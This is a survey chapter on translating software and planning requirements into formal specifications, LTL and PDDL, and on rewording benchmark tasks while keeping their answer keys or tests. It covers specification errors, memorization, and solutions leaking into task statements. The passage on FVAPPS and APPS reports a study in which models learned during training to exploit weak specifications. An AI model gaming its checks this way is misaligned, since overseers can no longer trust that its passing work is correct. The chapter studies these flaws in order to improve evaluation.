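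## Translating software requirements into contracts, temporal logic and planning problems

Requests for software are rarely precise, unlike most textbook theorems that people translate into Lean, so the translator has to supply conditions that the requester thought too obvious to mention.

### The missing half of a sorting contract

Amster and colleagues' faulty sorting contract demands increasing order and nothing else, so a program that returns an empty list meets it. In Dafny, a contract without this gap looks like this:

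```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
    ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The first `ensures` line requires each item in the output b to be no larger than any item after it. The second line is the missing clause. A multiset records how many times each item occurs but not their order, so the output must contain exactly the items in the input. Both lines are needed because a program could meet the first by returning [1,2,3] for every input, and the second by returning the input unchanged.

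Weaker versions of the second line can look reasonable but accept wrong outputs. Requiring every output item to come from the input still allows an empty list. Requiring the two lists to have the same distinct items allows [1,2] as the sorted version of [2,1,1], and also requiring equal length still allows [1,2,2].

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The task is to sort only the items at positions divisible by three. The specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, the other positions to stay unchanged, and the chosen positions to be in order. Without the rearrangement condition, a program could satisfy the specification by writing 0 in every position it was supposed to sort.

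### Building the Vericoding Benchmark

Writing such contracts by hand is slow, so large collections depend on models. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs). They use "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it.

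Bursuc and colleagues took some tasks from existing verification benchmarks, which already had formal specifications. They took others from Python programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries such as NumPy, and a model wrote the specifications for these. They then deleted any existing program and proof, leaving a gap for the solver to fill.

Next, a model translated specifications from one language into the others. The target language's verifier checked each translation. If the verifier rejected it, the model received the error message and the history of earlier attempts, then tried again, up to a fixed number of times.

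One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. In the Verus version, the precondition restricts both inputs to zeros and ones. The postcondition requires the output to meet the same restriction and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. In the Lean version, the preconditions become assumptions of a theorem and the postconditions become its conclusion. Verus stores each bit in an eight-bit integer and Lean in an unbounded one, but this difference does not matter because the bits can only be zero or one.

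Of the 883 Dafny specifications that came from APPS, a set of Python exercises, 677 passed compilation, formatting and quality checks. A model then translated those 677 into Lean and Verus, where 676 and 536 passed, respectively. Across the whole benchmark, 10,868 specifications passed, and Bursuc and colleagues used only these in their experiments. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the mix of tasks also differs between the languages.

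Giving the solver an English description as well made no significant difference. This is not very surprising, because the grader checks only the formal specification, so a solver gets no credit for meeting a condition in the description that the translator dropped.

### What the repair loop can fix

A verifier's error messages at this stage concern the form of the specification, such as an undeclared name or mismatched types. If a model misspells `multiset` while translating the sorting contract, it can correct the spelling or delete the line, and the verifier will accept either repair. The verifier never receives the original specification, so its feedback does not favour the correction over the deletion.

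Verifiers also compare programs with their contracts, but this offers no protection here because these tasks have no program yet. In the published Verus example, the gap contains the placeholder `assume(false)`, which assumes a contradiction and so meets any contract. Lean's `sorry` serves the same purpose.

Bursuc and colleagues therefore checked the meaning separately. They had a model compare each translation with its source and look for shortcuts, such as replacing a complex postcondition with `ensures true`. They also read a random sample and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. Some were faulty translations, and others came from human-written specifications that already failed to capture the English. They do not give the sample size, so the error rate is unknown.

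Comparing a translation with its source cannot catch a fault in the source, which a faithful translation will copy. This matters most for the Lean tasks, because 4,006 of the 6,368 that survived come from FVAPPS, an earlier collection whose specifications a model wrote from English descriptions. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, criticize FVAPPS because some of its specifications accept trivial programs, such as one that always returns zero. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found that models learned during training to exploit weak specifications in Dafny tasks derived from APPS.

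### An audit of human-written specifications

Thakur and colleagues wanted a benchmark without such loopholes, so they had people write the specifications. Their benchmark, CLEVER, contains Lean specifications for 161 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's. Thakur and colleagues described the specifications as complete and free of anything a solver could exploit.

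In CLEVER, a model must write a specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written one. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification. In the original tests, no system completed more than one of the 161 tasks.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, through the same steps. An agent that found the two specifications were not equivalent had to report, with reasons, whether one was wrong or both were defensible readings of the English. Sosso and colleagues merged and inspected Claude's reports and concluded that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were faulty. Thakur and colleagues reviewed and accepted every finding.

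The other two agents reached much the same verdict. Between them they blamed the human-written specification in 77 of 81 faulty entries. (The 81st entry has a faulty helper definition instead of a faulty specification.)

The table lists the causes. Five specifications have two causes each, so the numbers add up to 85.

| Cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "and" in place of "if ... then" | 15 | no program can pass when a modulus is 0 |
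| missing brackets | 12 | a rule about sorting order never applies |
| "for every" with the wrong range | 7 | a filter that always returns nothing passes |
| Lean's whole-number arithmetic | 4 | a score that should be negative becomes 0 |
| default values for missing items | 4 | the first letter of an empty string counts as the vowel A |
| wrong number types | 3 | a list must have a negative length |
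| a condition with a trivial alternative | 3 | a program asked for the longest string can return a shorter one |
| a trivial "there exists" | 2 | an empty list passes |
| misread task | 21 | a specification for encryption describes decryption |
| missing condition | 8 | a program that drops repeated items passes |
| missing special case | 4 | any answer is allowed for an empty string |
| extra or overly strict condition | 2 | the error margin is too small for an answer rounded to two decimals |

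The first eight rows list mistakes in using Lean, which affect 48 specifications. The last four concern the task itself and affect 34 specifications, including two that also have a Lean mistake.

The most common mistake is to write "the modulus is positive, and the answer is such-and-such" instead of "if the modulus is positive, the answer is such-and-such". When the modulus is 0, the "if" version allows any answer, but the "and" version is false whatever the program returns. Since a program has to meet its specification on every input, no program can meet the "and" version.

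Missing brackets tend to have the opposite effect. One task is to return a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last items is odd, and in descending order if the sum is even. In simplified form, the intended rule is (odd → ascending) ∧ (even → descending), where → means "if ... then" and ∧ means "and". Lean groups ∧ before →, so without the brackets it reads the rule as odd → ((ascending ∧ even) → descending). This constrains the output only when the sum is both odd and even, which is impossible, so the rule is vacuous.

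Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. Claude proved a program correct against 34 of the 81, including 13 of the 17 with a kind of fault that usually makes a specification too weak, and 21 of the other 64.

The audit also found 13 tasks where the human-written specification was sound but none of Claude's versions matched it, because the human's and Claude's versions were based on different readings of the English. For example, when a task asked for a filtered list, the human version accepted the items in any order, while Claude's required the original order.

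Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. CLEVER's theorem requires that any program meeting one specification on every input also meets the other, and vice versa. If no program can meet either specification, the theorem is true regardless of how else they differ. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

These errors had made models look much worse than they were. The best agent completed 59 of the 161 tasks under CLEVER's rule. Claude completed 151 when Sosso and colleagues instead accepted any specification that was a valid reading of the English. That figure depends on Claude's own judgement of which specifications were valid, although they inspected its arguments.

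By the same judgement, Claude's first run also contained 10 faulty specifications. After general advice about edge cases and structure, the number fell to 2. Most of its errors were missing or misstated conditions, and mistakes in using Lean were rare. CLEVER's specifications were harder to write in one respect, because Thakur and colleagues wanted a logical form that solvers could not copy into a program. CLEVER's 50% error rate is therefore a poor estimate for human authors in general. But it shows that 40 minutes of human writing and review per specification does not guarantee a correct result, and that a model's disagreement with a human reference is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

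### Specifications written beside faulty code

Often the program already exists and must be checked against the requirement. Showing the program to the model helps with the proof, because the verifier needs details about the program's loops and memory. But if the program is wrong, the model may copy its incorrect behaviour into the specification.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this question using 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models, with their thinking modes off, received each program and its English requirement without being told whether the program was correct. The models wrote contracts in ACSL, a contract language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against those contracts.

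A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful contract. Wang and colleagues call a contract correct if it matches the requirement and the faulty program fails it. They call it wrong if the program fails it but it does not match the requirement. The program passes a misled contract because the contract describes what the program does, and passes a weak one because the contract requires too little to expose the bug. They assigned these labels by running each program on up to 40 tests with the contract's conditions switched on. The table gives each result as a share of the 903 faulty programs.

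| Contract | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 24.6% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| wrong | 11.4% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| misled | 5.3% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| weak | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| unclassified | 9.1% | 33.6% | 12.8% |
| not well formed | 45.7% | 19.5% | 43.2% |

GPT-5.5 wrote far more well-formed contracts than the other two models but hardly more correct ones. Part of the difference is in the unclassified row, because GPT-5.5's contracts were often too complex for the tests to assess. The automatic labels also somewhat undercount correct contracts. In a sample of 150, people judged 41 correct, while the automatic method labeled 29 as correct.

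The split between misled and weak contracts is less certain than the total, because a program that has passed verification should rarely violate its contract in a test. However, people who labelled the same sample also found more misled contracts (48) than weak ones (27).

Misled and weak contracts matter most because they certify a faulty program. They are fairly rare in the table, partly because Frama-C rejects most contracts. Even when the program was correct, only 25% of GPT-5.5's contracts passed. Among the simplest faulty programs, which have no branches or loops and are easiest to verify, GPT-5.4-mini's contracts certified 29 of 72 and GPT-5.5's certified 9.

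Results on the correct programs suggest that copying the code makes a contract easier to verify. Contracts written from the code alone passed verification 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those written from both the code and the requirement. In one problem, the requirement describes a diamond built up layer by layer, and the program computes its number of cells as 2n(n−1)+1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a contract that repeats this formula. Frama-C verified it at once, but would have done so just as easily if the formula were wrong. Given the requirement too, GPT-5.5 defined the count layer by layer, which is closer to the English, and Frama-C could not complete the proof.

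Wang and colleagues then tried a two-stage method called RULER. The model first generates the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. It then writes the full contract with the code as an additional input, and revises it for up to three rounds using messages from Frama-C and a judging model's assessment. The judging model can stop the revisions even though verification has failed, if it rates the contract as matching the requirement. When the code has a bug, methods that stop only when verification passes would keep changing a correct contract until it matched the buggy code.

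Without revisions, separating the stages raised the number of correct contracts for faulty programs only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 across the three models. With revisions, the number reached 799, or 29.5%. GPT-5.5 gained least. Its share of well-formed contracts rose from 80.5% to 93.7%, but its share of correct contracts rose only from 26.0% to 27.8%, slightly lower than before the revisions. The correct share peaked after one round of revision and then fell, so the judge evidently did not stop the revisions soon enough.

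### Temporal logic

A contract describes a single call to a program, but a spacecraft's controller runs continuously, and its requirements concern what must happen and in what order. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for such requirements. G p means p holds at every moment, F p means p holds now or later, and p U q means q eventually holds and p holds until then.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one for finding the Sun and one for propulsion. Aerospace engineers and specialists in formal verification wrote a reference formula for each requirement. When simply asked to translate, GPT-4o wrote a valid formula for 89.3% of the requirements and the right formula for 43.8%. It found 98.5% of the basic facts, such as which mode the system is in or which value a sensor has, so most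 of its errors were in how it combined them.

Under one requirement, the output in a certain navigation mode "will be set to" one of four calculations. The reference formula has the form G(mode → F output), which allows a delay before the output is set. GPT-4o left out the F, so its version requires the output to be set as soon as the mode begins. This is too strong because it rejects a controller that sets the output after a short delay. The engineers knew which reading they meant, but the English alone could support either.

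Another requirement is that while two navigation modules are in use, the system must average their angles unless it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference has the form G(two modules → (average U (switch or GPS))). GPT-4o's version requires averaging at any moment when two modules are in use and neither exception holds. It is weaker than the reference because it lets averaging stop once the two modules are no longer both in use, even if neither exception has occurred.

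But the reference formula is questionable too. Its U operator requires the switch to happen or the GPS signal to return eventually, so it rejects a flight on which the two modules work normally throughout and GPS never returns. "Unless" does not normally imply that the exception will occur. Logicians have a weaker form of "until" for such cases, and GPT-4o's formula, whatever its other faults, does not require the exception to occur.

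Ma and colleagues' own system, Req2LTL, has the model break each requirement into a tree of conditions and the relations between them. A conventional program then checks the tree's structure and converts it into a formula by fixed rules. With GPT-4o, every formula was syntactically valid and 88.4% were correct. Removing the check lowered validity by 9.8 percentage points and correctness by only 3.6, while removing the tree lowered correctness by 23 points. Most of the gain in correctness therefore came from dividing the requirement into parts, and the check mainly improved validity.

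### Planning problems

For planning, a model translates a request into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal, and a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from the starting state to the goal. Suppose someone asks for a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one, and the model omits the second condition. The planner can then return a valid plan that leaves the green block on the table.

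*Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations into planning problems were valid and seemed correct, but only 24.8% were actually correct. The benchmark covers three simple settings long standard in planning research, including one about stacking blocks. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is a 2024 model.

There is little newer evidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of AI agents, with searches that ran until late May 2026. Its main figure for PDDL is still 24.8% to 34.2% correct, from one benchmark. Seven of its nine main claims have the lowest certainty rating, which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different numbers.

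### Well formed and right

| Translation | Translator | Well formed | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval tasks into Rocq (Yang and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% |
| requirements with faulty C code into ACSL (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 26% |
| spacecraft requirements into LTL (Ma and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 89% | 44% |
| the same requirements | GPT-4o with Req2LTL | 100% | 88% |
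| planning requests into PDDL (*Planetarium*) | GPT-4o | 94% | 25% |

The gaps are not directly comparable because each study measured correctness differently. For example, experts compared the LTL formulas with a reference, while Wang and colleagues used tests.

The Rocq figure is the easiest to misread because it depends on what Gemini could prove. For each task, Yang and colleagues took known inputs and outputs, about 756 on average, and had Gemini try to prove that the specification accepts every correct output. They also took wrong outputs from deliberately damaged programs and rejected a specification if Gemini could prove that it accepts one of them. A specification counted as right only if it passed both tests. But when Gemini failed to prove that a specification accepts the correct outputs, either the specification was wrong or Gemini could not find the proof.

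Yang and colleagues had researchers with years of experience in theorem proving write and review specifications for all 164 HumanEval tasks. Gemini completed the proofs for correct outputs on only 30.5% of these, compared with 28% for its own specifications, so the 28% is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of accuracy. Yang and colleagues conclude that on simple tasks like these, models mostly fail by writing invalid Rocq and seldom by choosing the wrong behaviour. No model-written specification that passed every test with correct outputs then failed a test with a wrong output, although each task had only ten wrong outputs.

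## Rewording a task while keeping its answer key or tests

Paraphrasing a task, unlike translating it into a contract or theorem, changes only the text the solver reads. The original answer key or test suite still determines what passes.

Suppose a question says that pens come in packs of 12 and asks how many packs a teacher must buy to give 50 pupils a pen each. The answer key has 5. A rewriter shortens the question to "How many packs of 12 make up 50 pens?", and a careful solver replies 4⅙, which the checker marks wrong. A solver that memorized the original question replies 5 and passes. Faulty paraphrases therefore lower the scores of solvers that read the new text, but not of those that recall the old one. This is a problem because people often reword questions to find out which solvers are recalling them.

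Programming tasks have many right answers, so the effect of a paraphrase on grading depends on whether it drops or adds conditions on the output. If it drops one, a solver can follow the new text correctly and still fail, as with the earlier paraphrase that asked for a sorted list but left out "without repeats". If it only adds conditions, the test results don't reveal the change, because every solution that meets the new text also meets the original and so passes any tests that match the original.

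### Why people reword tasks

Tasks are usually reworded because models have seen the original questions before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this by giving a base model, one without training as an assistant, a benchmark question and letting it keep writing after it has answered. Given one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out the problems that follow it in the test set, in order. The model reproduced both question and reference answer in full for 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and 34.6% of GPQA-Main (graduate-level science). Two other recent base models reproduced much less of HumanEval, 9.1% and 6.7%.

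Paraphrasing leaked questions is faster than replacing them with new ones, costs almost nothing, and lets people reuse the existing answer key. People also reword questions to change their format, for instance from multiple choice to open-ended, or to get versions of a chosen difficulty.

### Paraphrasing six benchmarks

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each. They left the four answer options and their order unchanged and graded 34 models against the original key.

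Each model's score on the original questions was compared with its scores on 1,000 random mixtures of wordings, which used either the original or one of its paraphrases for each question. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did better on the originals, five did about the same and one did worse. The other five benchmarks showed a similar pattern. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings of a question for between 15% and 30% of the questions.

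The ranking of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties.

The figure of 28 out of 34 counts the models that lost accuracy, regardless of how much they lost. Random mixtures of thousands of questions have nearly identical scores, so even a small loss counts as worse. The sample of models is also uneven. Six of them had almost the same scores as one another, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, which is what a model would score by always picking the same option. These six probably explain much of why the smaller models with the most consistent answers tended to be the least accurate. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters,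 consistency and accuracy rose together.

### Three explanations for lost accuracy

A model may lose accuracy on a reworded task because it had memorized the original wording, because it reads unfamiliar wording badly, or because the rewording changed the right answer and the answer key no longer matches. Each cause has a different remedy, and the last is a fault in the test.

Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that memorization plays a part, because more models lost accuracy on the older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But the correlation was weak (−0.33), based on six benchmarks and not statistically significant.

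Their evidence that the paraphrases preserved meaning is also thin. Models gave more distinct answers to a question when it had more paraphrases, and they took this as a sign that the paraphrases varied the wording and preserved the sense. But the number of distinct answers can never fall when a paraphrase is added, and bad paraphrases would also raise it. They also point out that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrases. This suggests that neither set was worse than the other, but both could have contained the same share of faults. They left manual checks for later work.

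Two of the instructions to the paraphraser risked making the answer key wrong. The first was to avoid negations, which is hard to do safely with a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?". The second was to complete sentence fragments naturally. HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, gives the start of a passage and asks which of four endings comes next. If the paraphraser added its own ending, the option marked correct might no longer follow. The stable rankings do not rule this out, because a wrong key lowers the scores of all competent models by about the same amount.

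A study could separate these explanations by using questions published after the models were trained, which they cannot have memorized, and by having people check the paraphrases. Any remaining drop in scores would come from how the models process wording or from a change in difficulty. The 34-model study lacked these controls, so it shows that scores depend on wording but not why.

### Wrong answers in rewritten mathematics problems

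In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often three earlier rewriting methods leave a problem with a wrong reference answer. Auto-Dataset has a model write problems similar to an existing one. ITD rewords a problem and is supposed to preserve the relations between its numbers and the calculation it needs. VarBench turns a problem into a template with a small program that computes the answer, then fills in new numbers. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition-style problems at five levels of difficulty.

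| Method | Correct answers, GSM8K | Correct answers, MATH | MATH problems successfully rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 59.2% |

For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answers fell from around 90% at the two easiest levels of MATH to about 75–80% at the two hardest. Few of the rewritten problems were ambiguous or impossible, and that share did not rise with difficulty. Most of the faulty items were therefore sensible problems with wrong answers, and nobody would notice the errors without solving the problems. On a benchmark where 20% of the answers are wrong, a solver that gets every problem right would score about 80%.

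RePro avoids this by discarding the old answer and requiring a proof of the new one. The model Qwen3-Max first changes a problem's story, numbers or structure, and is instructed not to solve it. In one example, two notebooks of 50 pages for $5 become four sketchbooks of 80 sheets for $16, and the question is still the cost in cents per page or sheet. Qwen3-Max also screens out ambiguous or unrealistic problems.

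A second model then writes a Lean theorem that includes a proposed answer, in this example that 16 × 100 divided by 4 × 80 equals 5. Qwen3-Max compares the theorem with the English problem, and a third model gets up to three attempts to prove it. If Lean accepts a proof, Qwen3-Max copies the answer from the proof text, without calculating or simplifying anything, and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for. RePro discards any problem that fails one of these steps.

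The proof guarantees the answer to the Lean theorem, but a model still judges whether the theorem matches the English problem, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They ask Qwen3-Max three times and require the answer "consistent" each time. They use temperature zero, however, at which a model gives nearly the same reply to the same question, so the second and third votes add little.

Human auditors checked 600 of RePro's problems without seeing the Lean statements or the automatic verdicts, and found no errors. This suggests a true error rate below about 0.5%. They also audited 600 problems from each of the other methods and agreed with the automatic verdict on every one. People agree more easily on whether an answer is right than on whether a problem is clear, so a perfect record on both is surprising.

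RePro achieves its reliability by dropping problems. It kept 92% of the easiest MATH problems but only 34% of the hardest, and none of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American math competition. This was mostly because its prover is a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one should keep more. The omissions also make RePro look better in the comparison above. On the MATH problems that RePro rewrote, Auto-Dataset and ITD had correct answers 87% and 88% of the time, so part of their deficit came from harder problems that RePro had left out.

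Zhou and colleagues compared 13 small open models on original and rewritten MATH problems, with most wrong answer keys excluded. Many models were still less accurate on the rewrites. Qwen2-1.5B fell by 21 percentage points at the easiest level and by 10 to 12 at the next two. Some models improved, often because the new text stated more clearly what to find. The losses had almost no correlation with how much the wording or the size of the numbers had changed, and only a weak correlation (0.10 to 0.17) with the length of the solution or proof. Some of the new problems may be harder. Memorization is a plausible cause of the remaining losses, but the rewrites have new numbers and answers, so a model could also make arithmetic mistakes that it would not have made on the original.

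### Moving questions between formats

A rewrite can also keep a question's content but change the kind of answer required. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, had models turn multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones. In one of their examples, an economy has an income of 1,000, consumption of 700, government spending of 150, and investment of 250 − 1000r, where the interest rate r is 5%. Investment is therefore 200, and net exports are 1,000 − 700 − 150 − 200 = −50. The correct response is to choose −50 from four options in the multiple-choice version, to mark the statement that net exports are −50 as true in the true/false version, and to give the number in the open-ended version.

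These versions have the same content but differ in difficulty, since guessing gets half of the true/false questions right. An untrained GLM4-9B solved 63% of the true/false versions, 48% of the multiple-choice ones and 27% of the open ones.

Many multiple-choice questions cannot be made open-ended. For example, "Which of the following is incorrect?" has no answer without the list of options. Four models voted on each of 80,694 source questions, and 30,669 received the required three approvals. Two models then reviewed each rewrite, with another model settling disagreements, and 11,842 source questions remained.

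Three people then judged a sample of the rewrites, answering yes or no to whether each kept the meaning of the original. Of their individual judgements, 97.83% were yes, and all three people said yes for 93.88% of the sampled rewrites. These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 200 rewrites.

For grading, it matters more whether the stored answer still fits the rewritten question. 91.67% of the judgements were that it did, but all three people agreed on this for only 81.12% of the rewrites, so at least one person doubted the answer for nearly one rewrite in five. A rewrite can keep the meaning and still have a stored answer that doesn't fit, for example if the rewriter builds a true/false statement from a wrong option and labels it true.

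Liu and colleagues reduce the damage by writing three paraphrases in each format and counting the format as solved if the model gets two of them right. One wrong answer in the key then doesn't affect the result for a model that gets the other two right, but two wrong answers in the same format do. Their strictest measure, the share of questions that a model solves in all four formats, is the most vulnerable because a fault in any format can affect it. For GLM4-9B, this share rose from 12.1% to 19.6% after training on all four formats, but stayed at 12.1% after extra multiple-choice practice. The comparison is more reliable than the percentages themselves because the same flawed items count against the model before and after training.

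### Rewriting towards a chosen difficulty

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, rewrite questions because some benchmarks have gaps in difficulty. If a test has easy and hard questions but few in between, a model can improve a lot on medium questions without raising its score.

They estimate each question's difficulty from the results of a range of models, 12 for most benchmarks. In their formula, a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting the formula to all the results puts each question's difficulty on a common scale.

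Their method, BenchFill, finds the widest gap on this scale and aims to add a question at its midpoint. A rewriting model writes variations of existing questions near the gap, given their difficulties. GPT-5.4 checks whether the answer to each variation is correct, and the calibration models attempt it to measure its difficulty. The variations closest to the midpoint become the starting points for the next round, for up to eight rounds, and people review the final choice. With three new questions per benchmark, BenchFill reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average, close to the 35% that perfectly placed questions would achieve.

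The new questions join the benchmark alongside the old ones and have their own answers. A variation is meant to be a different task, so it can depart from its source as long as its own answer is right. But difficulty is measured by how models perform, so a question with a wrong key appears very hard because capable models "fail" it, and an ambiguous question appears moderately hard because models interpret it differently. A search that selects questions by apparent difficulty can therefore select faulty ones, which makes the answer check and the human review more important here than in ordinary paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues used both when they expanded four competition benchmarks, including the 2024 to 2026 AIME sets, from 30 or 40 questions each to between 50 and 80.

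### Problem statements written from the tests

Software tasks add another complication because the original text may be missing or unusable. In *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) define a repair task as a description of the problem, a codebase and a set of tests. The solver sees the description and the code, then submits a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes the tests.

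GitHub, a site for sharing code, has plenty of material for such tasks. Users report problems in "issues", and developers propose code changes in "pull requests". But many pull requests have no issue attached, and their descriptions make poor tasks because developers often write them after fixing the problem and may explain the fix.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, built Scale-SWE, a system that writes the missing problem statements. It produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests. One agent sets up the software so that it runs. Another writes tests from the pull request, including the developer's code change, and can run them. Some tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new, while others must pass on both, to catch changes that break something else. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the problem statement, with access to the pull request, the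 code change, the codebase and the tests.

The model that rewrites the task is shown the tests because a solver could otherwise face requirements it can't know about. Suppose a program rejects two-digit years, and the developer fixed this by adding a function called `expand_year`. If a test calls `expand_year`, a solver that repairs the program in some other way will fail. A model that has seen the tests can name the function in the task statement, which makes it possible for the solver to pass. Zhao and colleagues found that statements based only on the pull request often diverged from what the tests measured.

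But the statement now requires a particular function name, which makes it stricter than the request of the user, who wanted two-digit years to work and never cared about the name. The statement may also be too lenient. If the tests try only years from 00 to 50, a statement fitted to them may not mention that 99 should work too, and a program that still rejects 99 can then satisfy both the statement and the tests. Half of the tasks have at most two tests that distinguish the old code from the new, which is little evidence of what a developer intended.

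Fitting the statement to the tests also removes a way to detect faulty tasks. When different people write the issue and the tests, a mismatch between the two texts shows that something is wrong with the task. In Scale-SWE, the tests come from the code change, and the statement comes from the code change and the tests. The statement and tests will therefore tend to match even if all three fail to reflect what the user needed.

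Four doctoral students audited 100 of the tasks and judged 94 valid, meaning that they had a working set-up, sound tests and an accurate statement. Allowing for sampling error, this implies that about 3,000 to 12,000 of the 100,000 tasks are faulty. The automatic checks confirm that the developer's fix passes the tests, but other correct fixes might still fail. The tasks are still useful for training. A model trained on successful attempts at them solved 64% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks. The same model trained in the same way on two older collections solved 54.8% and 54.6%.

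### Statements that give away the solution

A model that sees the code change when writing the task may also reveal it. Scale-SWE's instructions forbid this, and other systems that show the writer the code change take similar precautions. Under the rewriting instructions in the benchmark *BeyondSWE* (2026), task statements should read like issues, keep what a user could observe and leave out details of the solution. In the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a model writes each training instruction from the code change, the issue and the surrounding code.

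In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), the model that writes the task statements is given the pull request description and the code change, and a filter removes suspicious statements. To test the result, its developers generated statements for 509 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that already had reference statements, and had a model compare the two sets. According to that comparison, 77.0% of the new statements added no detail about the implementation and 23.0% added some, including 12 statements (2.4% of the total) that explicitly gave away the solution.

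These figures count only what the new statements reveal beyond the reference statements, which also had leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an audit of the same benchmark, found instructions that copied details of the tests or the solution, and long lists of requirements that often transcribed the developer's fix. It also found tests that enforced requirements missing from the instruction. Because of these and other defects, such as faulty test set-ups, the auditors repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

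Task statements written by people also give solutions away. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues of the original SWE-bench, whose statements are real GitHub issues. In about a third of the cases where a model's fix had passed, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Comparing this share with the 23.0% does not show whether people or models leak more, because it is a share of successful fixes rather than of all statements.

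A leak makes a task easier without changing which solutions are correct, so it is not drift. But trying to remove leaks can cause drift. For example, the name `expand_year` tells the solver part of the design, but the tests require it. If the writer deletes the name to avoid a leak, the task statement no longer specifies everything the tests require.

### Rewording SWE-bench with a check for lost conditions

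Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, wanted to know how much of a model's success on SWE-bench Verified comes from memory. They started from issues that people had written and kept the existing tests. In a preliminary experiment, they revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without the code, and had experts look for details the model could not have worked out. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of memorization, and in more than 18% the model recalled parts of the actual fix or tests.

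One model rewords the issue by reordering and paraphrasing it and removing details that seem inessential. A second model checks that every condition defining the task is still there and restores any that are missing or weakened. An engineer then reviews the result. This procedure checks the new statement against the original issue, whereas Scale-SWE's writer fits the statement to the tests. Any disagreement between the original issue and its tests will therefore remain after the rewording.

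Chen and colleagues also disguised the code by renaming files, functions and variables throughout each codebase, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting some of the code near the fault without changing what it did. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
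| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

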